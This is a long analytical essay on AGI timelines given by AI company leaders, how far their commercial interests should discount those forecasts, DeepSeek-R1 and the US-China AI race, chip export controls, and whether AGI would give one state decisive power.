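Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the earliest dates of the three. In August 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In an October 2024 essay he described "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, and said it could come as early as 2026. The first forecast has arguably come true. The second is hard to score because it sets no latest date.

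Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, used to be the most cautious. According to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), he long put AGI at least five to ten years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) lists his 2026 estimates. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years. The June estimate implies roughly mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October estimate roughly late 2028 to late 2029.

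Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Almost no human could pass that test, so it is a much stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

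These differences matter because one company says AGI is already here. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the new GPT-6 Astra model qualified. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) gives the definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans and quotes Brockman as leaving readers to decide for themselves. The following month, Hassabis gave his estimate of two to three years. The two men could agree about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

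### The argument from commercial interest

The skeptics' case for ignoring these forecasts has three premises.

1. AI companies gain when people believe that AGI is near.
2. Outsiders cannot check the claims.
3. A claim that nobody can check deserves little weight when it comes from someone who gains by it.

There is plenty of evidence for the first. When Altman announced his confidence in January 2025, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029, according to TIME, so it needed investors who believed in something much bigger than its current business. O'Shaughnessy also described a political benefit. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he talked about systems that OpenAI might never be able to build, which won him praise from both parties for candor and let him avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright. His proposed licensing scheme was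 "not for what these models are capable of today".

For a time, OpenAI and Microsoft both had money at stake in when AGI was declared. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would have lost access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which their contract reportedly defined as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's board had discretion over the declaration. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to want the declaration delayed. TIME cited Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as a doubter inside the industry who found categorical declarations about AGI "over the top". His doubts may have been sincere, but his company had a financial interest in them, just as OpenAI had in Altman's confidence.

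That clause no longer applied by the time of the Astra launch. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) quoted Brockman as saying that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Some practitioners in the 2026 survey likewise accused companies of bending the definitions.

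AI companies' forecasts can be biased without anyone lying. O'Shaughnessy worried that developers might let "their own marketing hype color their perceptions", so an executive's obvious sincerity is not much reassurance.

The third premise is the weak one if "little weight" is taken to mean none. A forecast is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030. A chief executive would predict it with 90 percent probability if it were coming and 60 percent if it were not. After hearing the prediction, the analyst should raise the estimate to

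(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27,

or 27 percent. If the executive would say the same thing either way, the estimate should stay at 20.

By the same reasoning, a change in a forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. Hassabis was already selling AI when he said AGI was five to ten years away, so a constant commercial interest would not explain why he now says two to three. But his interests did change somewhat. 澎湃新闻 reports that he based his new estimate partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and hoped to begin its first human trial by the end of the year.

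### What insiders can see

Company leaders know things outsiders don't, which is the obvious reply to the skeptics. They see models months before release, and they know the results of failed experiments and the plans for the next training run. Someone who had watched reasoning models improve inside OpenAI during 2024 had good reason to expect more progress than the public did.

The advantage is greatest for the next model and fades after that. A leader who has tested the system due out in six months knows a lot about the coming year and much less about 2029. Closeness to the work may also make leaders overconfident. 龙 reports that in the July interview Altman admitted he might be too confident about the company's progress and forthcoming models.

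A company's spending is harder to fake than its leaders' statements. OpenAI committed to so much computing power that suppliers told Altman he was crazy, which suggests it really believed progress would continue. But in early 2025, around the time of Altman's confident post, the company branched out into consumer apps and media in case its revenue grew too slowly to pay for that computing. Altman now calls this a mistake. The expansion doesn't contradict his forecast, since AGI could arrive and earn little at first, but it shows that OpenAI was less sure of its commercial future than an investor might have gathered from the post.

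### Scoring the forecasts

Past forecasts can be checked against outcomes without judging the forecasters' motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who has written for years about the case for AGI by 2030, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In his comparison, superforecasters and the general public did worst because they expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

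Some of the other forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found absurdly fast, projected only $38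 billion a year in revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

This undermines skeptics' common practice of setting aside the companies' dates and using a survey of independent researchers instead, as Kannegieter did in 2024. Those researchers had less reason to exaggerate, but their estimate for mathematics was off by 28 years.

The companies do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and Altman's that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks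 the most prominent predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones. It also gives a forecast that comes true a year late the same grade as one that never comes true. Todd's method penalizes lateness less, so the two results are compatible.

At least one group of outsiders forecast 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that had asked people to predict AI's test scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for two other tests were also fairly close. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is therefore too sweeping for 2025, although it fits 2026 well.

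These results don't directly show that the leaders' AGI forecasts are reliable. The forecasts that Todd scored were mostly about test results, revenue and other measurable quantities, over periods of a year or two. AGI has no agreed test, and most of the dates the leaders predicted for it have not come yet. The 18 months were also a period of unusually fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same executives would have had the worst record, so their success in this one period can't show whether they have good judgment or simply always predict fast progress.

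Even if Todd's rule of thumb is right, it gives different dates depending on how it is applied. If developments arrive up to a year later than company leaders predict, however far ahead they look, then Hassabis's forecast of two to three years means AGI between late 2028 and late 2030. If developments take up to three times as long as predicted, the range is late 2028 to late 2035. The second range includes dates Hassabis himself would have given in 2025.

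Altman has conceded a different kind of error. He expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry as soon as it came out in 2023, but it did not. In August 2026 he said that the economy has enormous inertia and that everyone had been too optimistic about timing, according to 字母榜's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026). His account supports O'Shaughnessy's premise that AI's effects are gradual. It also suggests that officials should trust company leaders more on what AI will be able to do than on how soon it will change an economy or an army.

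### How security analysts used the forecasts

Security analysts have mostly treated AI companies' claims as possibilities to plan for. Mitre opened his 2025 Senate testimony with a hypothetical announcement by an AI company, and listeners could find the question it raised useful without believing any real announcement. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who heard that a company had reached AGI wanted to know first whether the claim was true. Kannegieter, responding to a former OpenAI employee's forecast, argued mainly about data and reasoning and said little about motives.

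The people who explained why they had moved toward earlier dates seem to have done so mainly because of what AI had been shown to do. Patel cited AI's success in mathematics, Cotra cited a measured time horizon, and Davidson cited METR's assessment of Anthropic. Practitioners in the 2026 survey who had shortened their forecasts gave a similar reason. The executives may still have had an indirect influence by persuading people that the subject was worth following.

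Davidson's case shows that information from inside a company can persuade people when a forecast alone doesn't. METR and Naam each interpreted facts that companies supplied. METR drew its own conclusion from Anthropic's evidence, and Naam drew a much less flattering one from OpenAI's and Google's figures.

### Why both sides can accept government testing

Independent testing by the government weakens the second premise, that outsiders cannot check the claims, and makes it less important to settle the first. If officials can measure what an unreleased model does, they don't have to guess at its maker's motives. Testing gives skeptics a way to expose hype and people who expect AGI soon a way to warn the government in time. It also addresses O'Shaughnessy's complaint that leaders couldn't judge claims about AI, and Mitre's call for officials who understand the technology. Testing is also much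 less burdensome than the licensing that O'Shaughnessy opposed, as long as a company doesn't have to pass before training a model.

Testing models also fits the companies' stated positions, although these conflict. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he wanted governments to limit how far models' intelligence may exceed people's. Nobody could enforce such a limit without measuring the models. Hassabis thinks that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be wrong, and worse than no laws. Testing is one way to gain that understanding.

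Some practitioners fear that relying on industry for expertise will lead to policy capture, in which rules benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Testing reduces that danger only if the government employs people who can design the tests and interpret the results without the companies' help.

A test can show whether a model finds software vulnerabilities or completes a week's work unaided, but it can't show that AGI is two years away. Repeated tests would at least let officials measure the trend in capabilities themselves. Officials could also ask companies to predict the next model's scores, which would build a track record for the companies' forecasts much faster than waiting for AGI.

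The Astra launch showed how far governments were from this. OpenAI itself determined that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and blocked the most advanced cybersecurity abilities in the released versions. Brockman said that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes, but Constantin points out that the review was voluntary and explicitly not a form of approval. The European Commission may evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

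## What DeepSeek-R1 changed about the race with China

Some people in Washington wanted a race to AGI before most of the capital had heard of DeepSeek. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than human capabilities, according to its *Two Loops* (2026). Commissioners vote in secret, but the commission told The Washington Times (2025) there was no question that AGI was at the top of their lists.

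R1 can't have prompted the recommendation, which came two months before R1's release and two months after OpenAI released o1. Officials were already interested in AGI before o1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT. Citing WIRED, it also names RAND's Jason Matheny among the people behind the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China.

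### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab owned by High-Flyer, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, who runs both, founded the lab in 2023 to pursue AGI. In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, a conventional language model about as good as GPT-4. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched o1. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

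DeepSeek also published its method. Its researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. It learned to reason well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they fixed this, and a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fills in some details:

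1. They collected a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning to start the model off.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with rewards for correct answers, proper format and consistent language.
3. They had the model produce many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects, and trained it on the resulting 800,000 or so examples.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, in which another neural network scored answers by how well they matched people's preferences.

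The low cost came mostly from V3. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek's engineers programmed the chips at a low level to get around the slow connections. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributed the result to clever buying of hardware, expertise in running it and many small improvements, rather than any single breakthrough.

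The saving was also less unusual than it looked. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, says that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so on that trend alone, matching GPT-4 should have taken only about a sixth as much computing power.

### What the $5.6 million covers

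The $5.576 million training cost that newspapers quoted was for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those chip-hours amount to about 57 days of computing on the 2,048 chips the company says it used.

Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, which DeepSeek first disclosed in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither number includes staff, data, buildings, chip purchases or the hundreds of experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek had been open about most of these exclusions. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the reported cost of training V3. Those servers can also train and run other models, so the total isn't the cost of R1 alone. The training figures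 are more useful to a company that already has a data center and the recipe, while the server estimate is more useful to a government that wants to know who could build another DeepSeek from nothing.

Two accusations, if true, would make DeepSeek's achievement less impressive. One is that the company secretly used banned chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence of this and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s. It could not confirm which chips the company used.

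The other is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the evidence that DeepSeek did this "quite strong", because its early models often said they were ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the internet already contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing. But OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to Congress in February 2026, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), and Anthropic has reported large-scale copying by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek denies that its success depended on rivals' outputs.

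Analysts drew four conclusions from DeepSeek-R1, some much better supported than others: that reasoning methods spread quickly, that the American lead was short, that export controls had failed or had not yet taken effect, and that AGI was nearer.

### How fast reasoning methods spread

Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's partnerships with the federal government, told a conference in Washington on 2 June 2025 that before OpenAI released o1, her team had briefed senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. By Mulligan's count, DeepSeek caught up five months later. She called it a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

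OpenAI had been right about how long its lead would last, but it had expected an American lab to end it rather than a Chinese one. This is one executive's recollection, and Mulligan's job was to bring OpenAI closer to the government, but a company gains little by admitting that its lead was so short. If her recollection is accurate, the officials she briefed had no reason to be surprised in January 2025 that another company had matched o1, only that the company was Chinese.

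Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report and used to work on AI at the Pentagon, made the same distinction. He thought that DeepSeek's efficiency continued existing trends, and that the real surprise was that the company was Chinese. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, written for Carnegie a week after the release, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) expected other labs to reproduce R1's results soon. By the time Allen's report came out in March, researchers at American universities had reproduced some of them, and three other Chinese labs had announced models that they said could match o1.

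In *DeepSeek*, Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations asked the council's fellows for their reactions. Michael Horowitz thought R1 showed that the advantages of moving first "may be limited" for this generation of AI. That conclusion was well supported, but it is about catching up, and R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already surpassed with o3.

### How long the American lead is

Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, wrote in War on the Rocks that R1 had "humbled those who predicted that China was years behind". Allen thought American companies would probably still reach AGI first, but that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic, even with very aggressive export controls.

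Later estimates of China's lag were shorter. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, gave a more cautious estimate of "several months or more" in testimony to a House committee that April.

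The gap looks even smaller on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model there in February 2025, and that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Such a ranking probably understates the difference on hard problems, because two models can both answer an everyday question well.

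By the late summer of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing again. A Wall Street Journal reporter, in PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, described new open models from Moonshot and Alibaba as approaching the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at a much lower price. On 20 August Bloomberg ran the headline "US Lead in the AI Race with China Is Rapidly Narrowing" (listed in Hoover Institution 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks later, so the gap may have widened again. Outsiders also can't measure the full gap. Heim and Huang pointed out in *DeepSeek* in early 2025 that American companies keep their best capabilities private while Chinese companies publish theirs, which makes China look closer than it is.

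A lead of the same number of months is also a larger advantage when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original trend, a lab six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. At the faster rates of 2025 and 2026, they can handle tasks about three times as long. Even if estimates that the gap has held steady in months are correct, the gap in ability could therefore be growing, assuming that both countries are on the same curve.

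### Whether export controls failed

R1 appeared to show that the chip controls hadn't worked. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. CSIS's short commentary *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* said that R1 had arrived "contrary to what export controls promised", which differs in emphasis from Allen's report for the same think tank.

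Most of the specialists who wrote in detail disagreed. They argued mainly that R1 was a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek had trained it largely on chips it could buy legally. The October 2022 rules banned chips that were both powerful and fast at communicating with one another. Within months, Nvidia got around them with the H800, which had slower connections. Officials told Allen that the administration knew about the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the H800 until October 2023, and by then Nvidia had sold huge numbers of chips to China. DeepSeek's parent had also bought 10,000 of an earlier model, the A100, before there were any restrictions.

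Lin and Heim also rejected the idea that scarcity had helped. If less computing power led to better research, they wrote, startups with few chips would be leading the field. Liang seemed to agree, since he had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Sebastian Elbaum, at the council, thought that a lack of the best hardware had probably driven some of DeepSeek's cleverest work. Both claims can be true, because a shortage can force engineers to find savings and still hold back their work overall.

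Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie distinguished two theories of what the export controls could achieve. R1 cast serious doubt on the optimistic theory, that they could stop China from training any highly capable model. It did not undermine the more realistic theory, that they would slow China down, especially in running AI for large numbers of users. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was too early to weaken the controls and that the facts might favor strengthening them.

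Winter-Levy also predicted that a gap might reopen as American companies moved to newer chips that China couldn't buy. On the Arena scores, it had reopened only slightly by March 2026. Other evidence suggests that the controls did slow DeepSeek. In *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, Yang writes that export rules, a shortage of chips, and Beijing's pressure on companies to use Huawei chips delayed its next model, R2. Chan also testified that the controls had slowed China in the near term but might speed up its chip industry in the long term. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023.

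Almost any result fits the theory that the controls slow China down. Supporters can credit the controls if the gap grows and blame a shrinking gap on smuggling, computers rented abroad, distillation or President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. All of these factors are real, but supporters should say how small a gap would persuade them that the policy isn't worthwhile.

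### Whether China is racing to AGI

The commission's Manhattan Project analogy suggests a rival with the same goal. Several analysts doubt that China has it.

Chan told the House committee, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes three things that Chinese companies and officials care about more than AGI.

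The first is efficiency. Chinese labs have designed models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and have found ways to save memory by storing parameters as less precise numbers. The second is adoption. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The third is putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. Chan names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

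The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that Beijing wants both breakthroughs in general intelligence and wide use of AI across the economy, and sees each as helping the other. Its evidence includes the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which Jamestown says turned goals linked to AGI into national targets. Chan cites the same plan as evidence that China is concentrating on applications. Part of the disagreement may be about language, because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI.

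The actions of Chinese companies are also hard to interpret. A lab with few chips will work on efficiency whether or not it wants AGI, and DeepSeek did so while openly pursuing it. Work on robots is just as ambiguous. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought that doubts language models will lead to AGI and expects machines to get there by learning from the physical world. People who believe this would consider building humanoid robots a form of AGI research. According to the same article, the view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity has more influence in practice.

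China's reaction to the H200 is better evidence of how urgently it is pursuing AGI. When the United States allowed sales of the chip, China limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was two years away and would decide its rivalry with America would probably have bought every chip it could. China's leaders may want AGI eventually, but they don't seem to be rushing to build it.

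CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes published in August 2026, takes a position between Chan's and Jamestown's. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's behavior and concludes that a messy, still-developing mix of all four describes it best. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. That seems about right, since there is evidence on both sides, although such a flexible conclusion would be hard to prove wrong.

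At a CNAS event in the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked from the audience why the AI race hadn't done more to destabilize US-China relations. If Xi Jinping believed what American labs say about AI, Krejsa said, he should find even a narrow American lead "nearly intolerable" (Rinehart 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). The panel mostly left the question unanswered. One possible answer is that Xi doesn't believe the labs. Another, given R1, is that he believes them but stays calm because a country that can catch up in a few months has less to fear from being second.

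In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, former under secretary of defense Colin Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing in several races rather than one, including those for the best models, computing power, global standards and AI in machines. Winning one doesn't mean winning the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but the two countries' best models already differ only marginally on everyday tasks such as summarizing documents. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas.

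Kahl's argument assumes that no single milestone, including AGI, would decide the competition. Someone who thinks the first country to build AGI will soon lead in everything else could accept all his facts about 2026 and still call the competition a race, but could no longer cite China's behavior as evidence that both sides see it that way.

### Whether R1 made AGI seem nearer

Few analysts at these institutions said that R1 had brought AGI closer. Lin and Heim mentioned AGI once, to report that industry leaders were increasingly confident of reaching it. Among the council's fellows, Sebastian Mallaby came nearest to saying that R1 was a step toward AGI. He noted that R1 had trained on problems generated by models, and thought this might have solved the shortage of good training material.

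R1 shouldn't have moved forecasts much. If its efficiency was on trend, as Allen and RAND both said, forecasts based on the trend already included it. Allen did project that AI performance at the end of 2028 would be more than 36,000 times better than at the start of 2025, but he got that figure by compounding Epoch AI's combined growth rate for computing and algorithms, 13.8-fold a year, over four years. He called the calculation "highly oversimplified". It measures growth in the resources that go into AI, and nobody knows how much more capable those resources would make it.

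R1 gave skeptics one new piece of evidence. OpenAI had kept o1's methods secret, so in late 2024 an outsider could suspect that they involved some expensive trick. R1-Zero showed that a fairly simple procedure could produce strong reasoning in mathematics and code. That made continued progress more likely, but it was a technical point, and most of the commentary in Washington was about other issues.

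Some analysts took R1 as a reason to pay less attention to AGI. Kat Duffy, another fellow at the council, argued that America was focused on AGI and ever larger models, while most countries needed useful AI soon. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie distinguished a race to build the most powerful model, perhaps AGI, from a race to build cheap and useful ones, and thought R1 had shifted attention to the second. By July 2025, on a panel described in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Mulligan was worried that America could "win the race to AGI" and then find that people were too scared to use it.

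The changes of mind that people reported were about China. The humbled forecasters Chilukuri described had misjudged how far behind it was. Paul Scharre also seemed to rate China's position more highly in 2025 than in 2023. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that had recommended the AGI program, said in May 2025 that the Chinese were "doing better than we think they are", according to The Washington Times. The commission had already given AGI top priority, so he had no need to change his view of it.

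*Two Loops*, a later paper by one of the commission's working groups, warns of a different danger: China's factories produce valuable data as they use AI, and open models let them do so with less advanced chips. Even completely successful controls on the computing power that companies use for training might not prevent factories from producing this data. The staff paper doesn't withdraw the 2024 recommendation, but the advantage it describes doesn't require AGI.

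The CNAS report *Red Lines*, summarized in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), argues that advanced Chinese models threaten American security however large the American lead is, and that policymakers should measure the danger in absolute terms. Winter-Levy had drawn a similar lesson in the first week. He thought R1 would intensify the race but that neither country was likely to hold a lasting monopoly on extremely powerful AI, so governments should start working out how to live peacefully once several of them have it.

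## Whether AGI would give a state decisive power

A race to AGI matters most if the winner gains an advantage the loser cannot soon match. A lead in AI is decisive if it lets one state impose its will on its rivals. Analysts who agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 can still disagree about whether it would give any state such a lead. Much of their disagreement would be about factories, armies and nuclear weapons, so the release of a better AI model does little to resolve it.

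### The case for decisive advantage

The argument has four premises.

1. One state gets AGI before its rivals.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to use.
3. It quickly turns AGI into military or economic power.
4. Its rivals have no way to offset that power.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the strong form of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Their argument is about superintelligence, so its premises are easier to accept than they would be for AI that only matches people.

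They expect a lead to last because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the leader would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that started its own recursion six months later would end that year five years behind, measured at the old pace of research.

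Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up weapons research of every kind, and they describe two levels of military advantage it could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its enemies while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove nuclear deterrence as well. A state might achieve this with sensors that expose missile submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or a missile shield that stops whatever survives a first strike. They suggest that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

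Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence to compress a century of military advances into less than a decade. He also thought the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and far outgrow its rivals' economies.

The argument requires all four premises to be true, so its conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. Hypothetically, someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give decisive advantage about a 24 percent chance. If they give each premise a 50 percent chance, that falls to about 6 percent.

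### Whether the lead would last

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in a little over four months, and most later estimates put China only months behind the United States. This is the best evidence against a lasting lead, but it comes from a period when people still did most AI research. If AI did the research ten times as fast, a four-month lead could be enough to gain a decisive advantage.

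Sytsma (2026) examined an economic version of the question for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely AI is used, and the amount of hardware. Imitation tends to close these gaps, but feedback tends to widen them because better AI can speed up AI research, wide use produces lessons that improve the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Each run gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and follows both economies for 20 years.

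In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In about a fifth, the two economies were on course to converge. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs heading toward convergence. The outcome depended more on whether the leader's advantages compounded. The number of months between American and Chinese models therefore doesn't show whether the lead is dangerous, since a three-month lead could be dangerous and a two-year lead could be harmless.

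These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model sets how fast a technology gap shrinks or grows by itself, and Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.5. Any value above zero makes a lead self-reinforcing, so about five in eight runs assumed one from the start. Of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a self-reinforcing lead. The other 4 percent are more surprising, because they show that ordinary reinvestment can produce extreme dominance without self-improving AI.

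The follower's ability to prevent the hundredfold gap also depended on the cause. Sytsma had the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest restrictions prevented the gap 93 percent of the time when there was no self-reinforcing technology lead, but 12 percent of the time when there was one.

Sytsma assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labor and that people stay in control of it. The report also states that economic dominance does not mean the leader can coerce anyone.

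### Turning AGI into power

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how a state would benefit. Success in building it, he writes, "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Sometimes this might not work at all. Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

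- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- greater influence over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- downstream political effects.

Losing control of AGI would most likely weaken a state, and the first state to have AGI would also be the first to face whatever goes wrong with it. The political effects of AGI could strengthen or weaken a state. A country whose workers lose their jobs to AGI might become richer but harder to govern, and Stokes recommends programs to cushion the effects on society.

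Stokes also doubts that there will be a clear moment when one state "has" AGI. He divides the future into four phases: two rival states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. But he warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. In that case, the states might not know which of them had won.

Stokes disputes that AGI would automatically give a state decisive power, but he doesn't treat second place as safe. He recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and run an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from building it.

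Military experience supports him on the delay. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told OpenAI researchers that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. The researchers' paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), reports that many of the security leaders they interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor.

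If adoption determines how quickly AI has effects, rapid progress in the technology doesn't answer Stokes's objection. For the same reason, someone who no longer doubts the technology can still accept O'Shaughnessy's premise that AI's effects are gradual.

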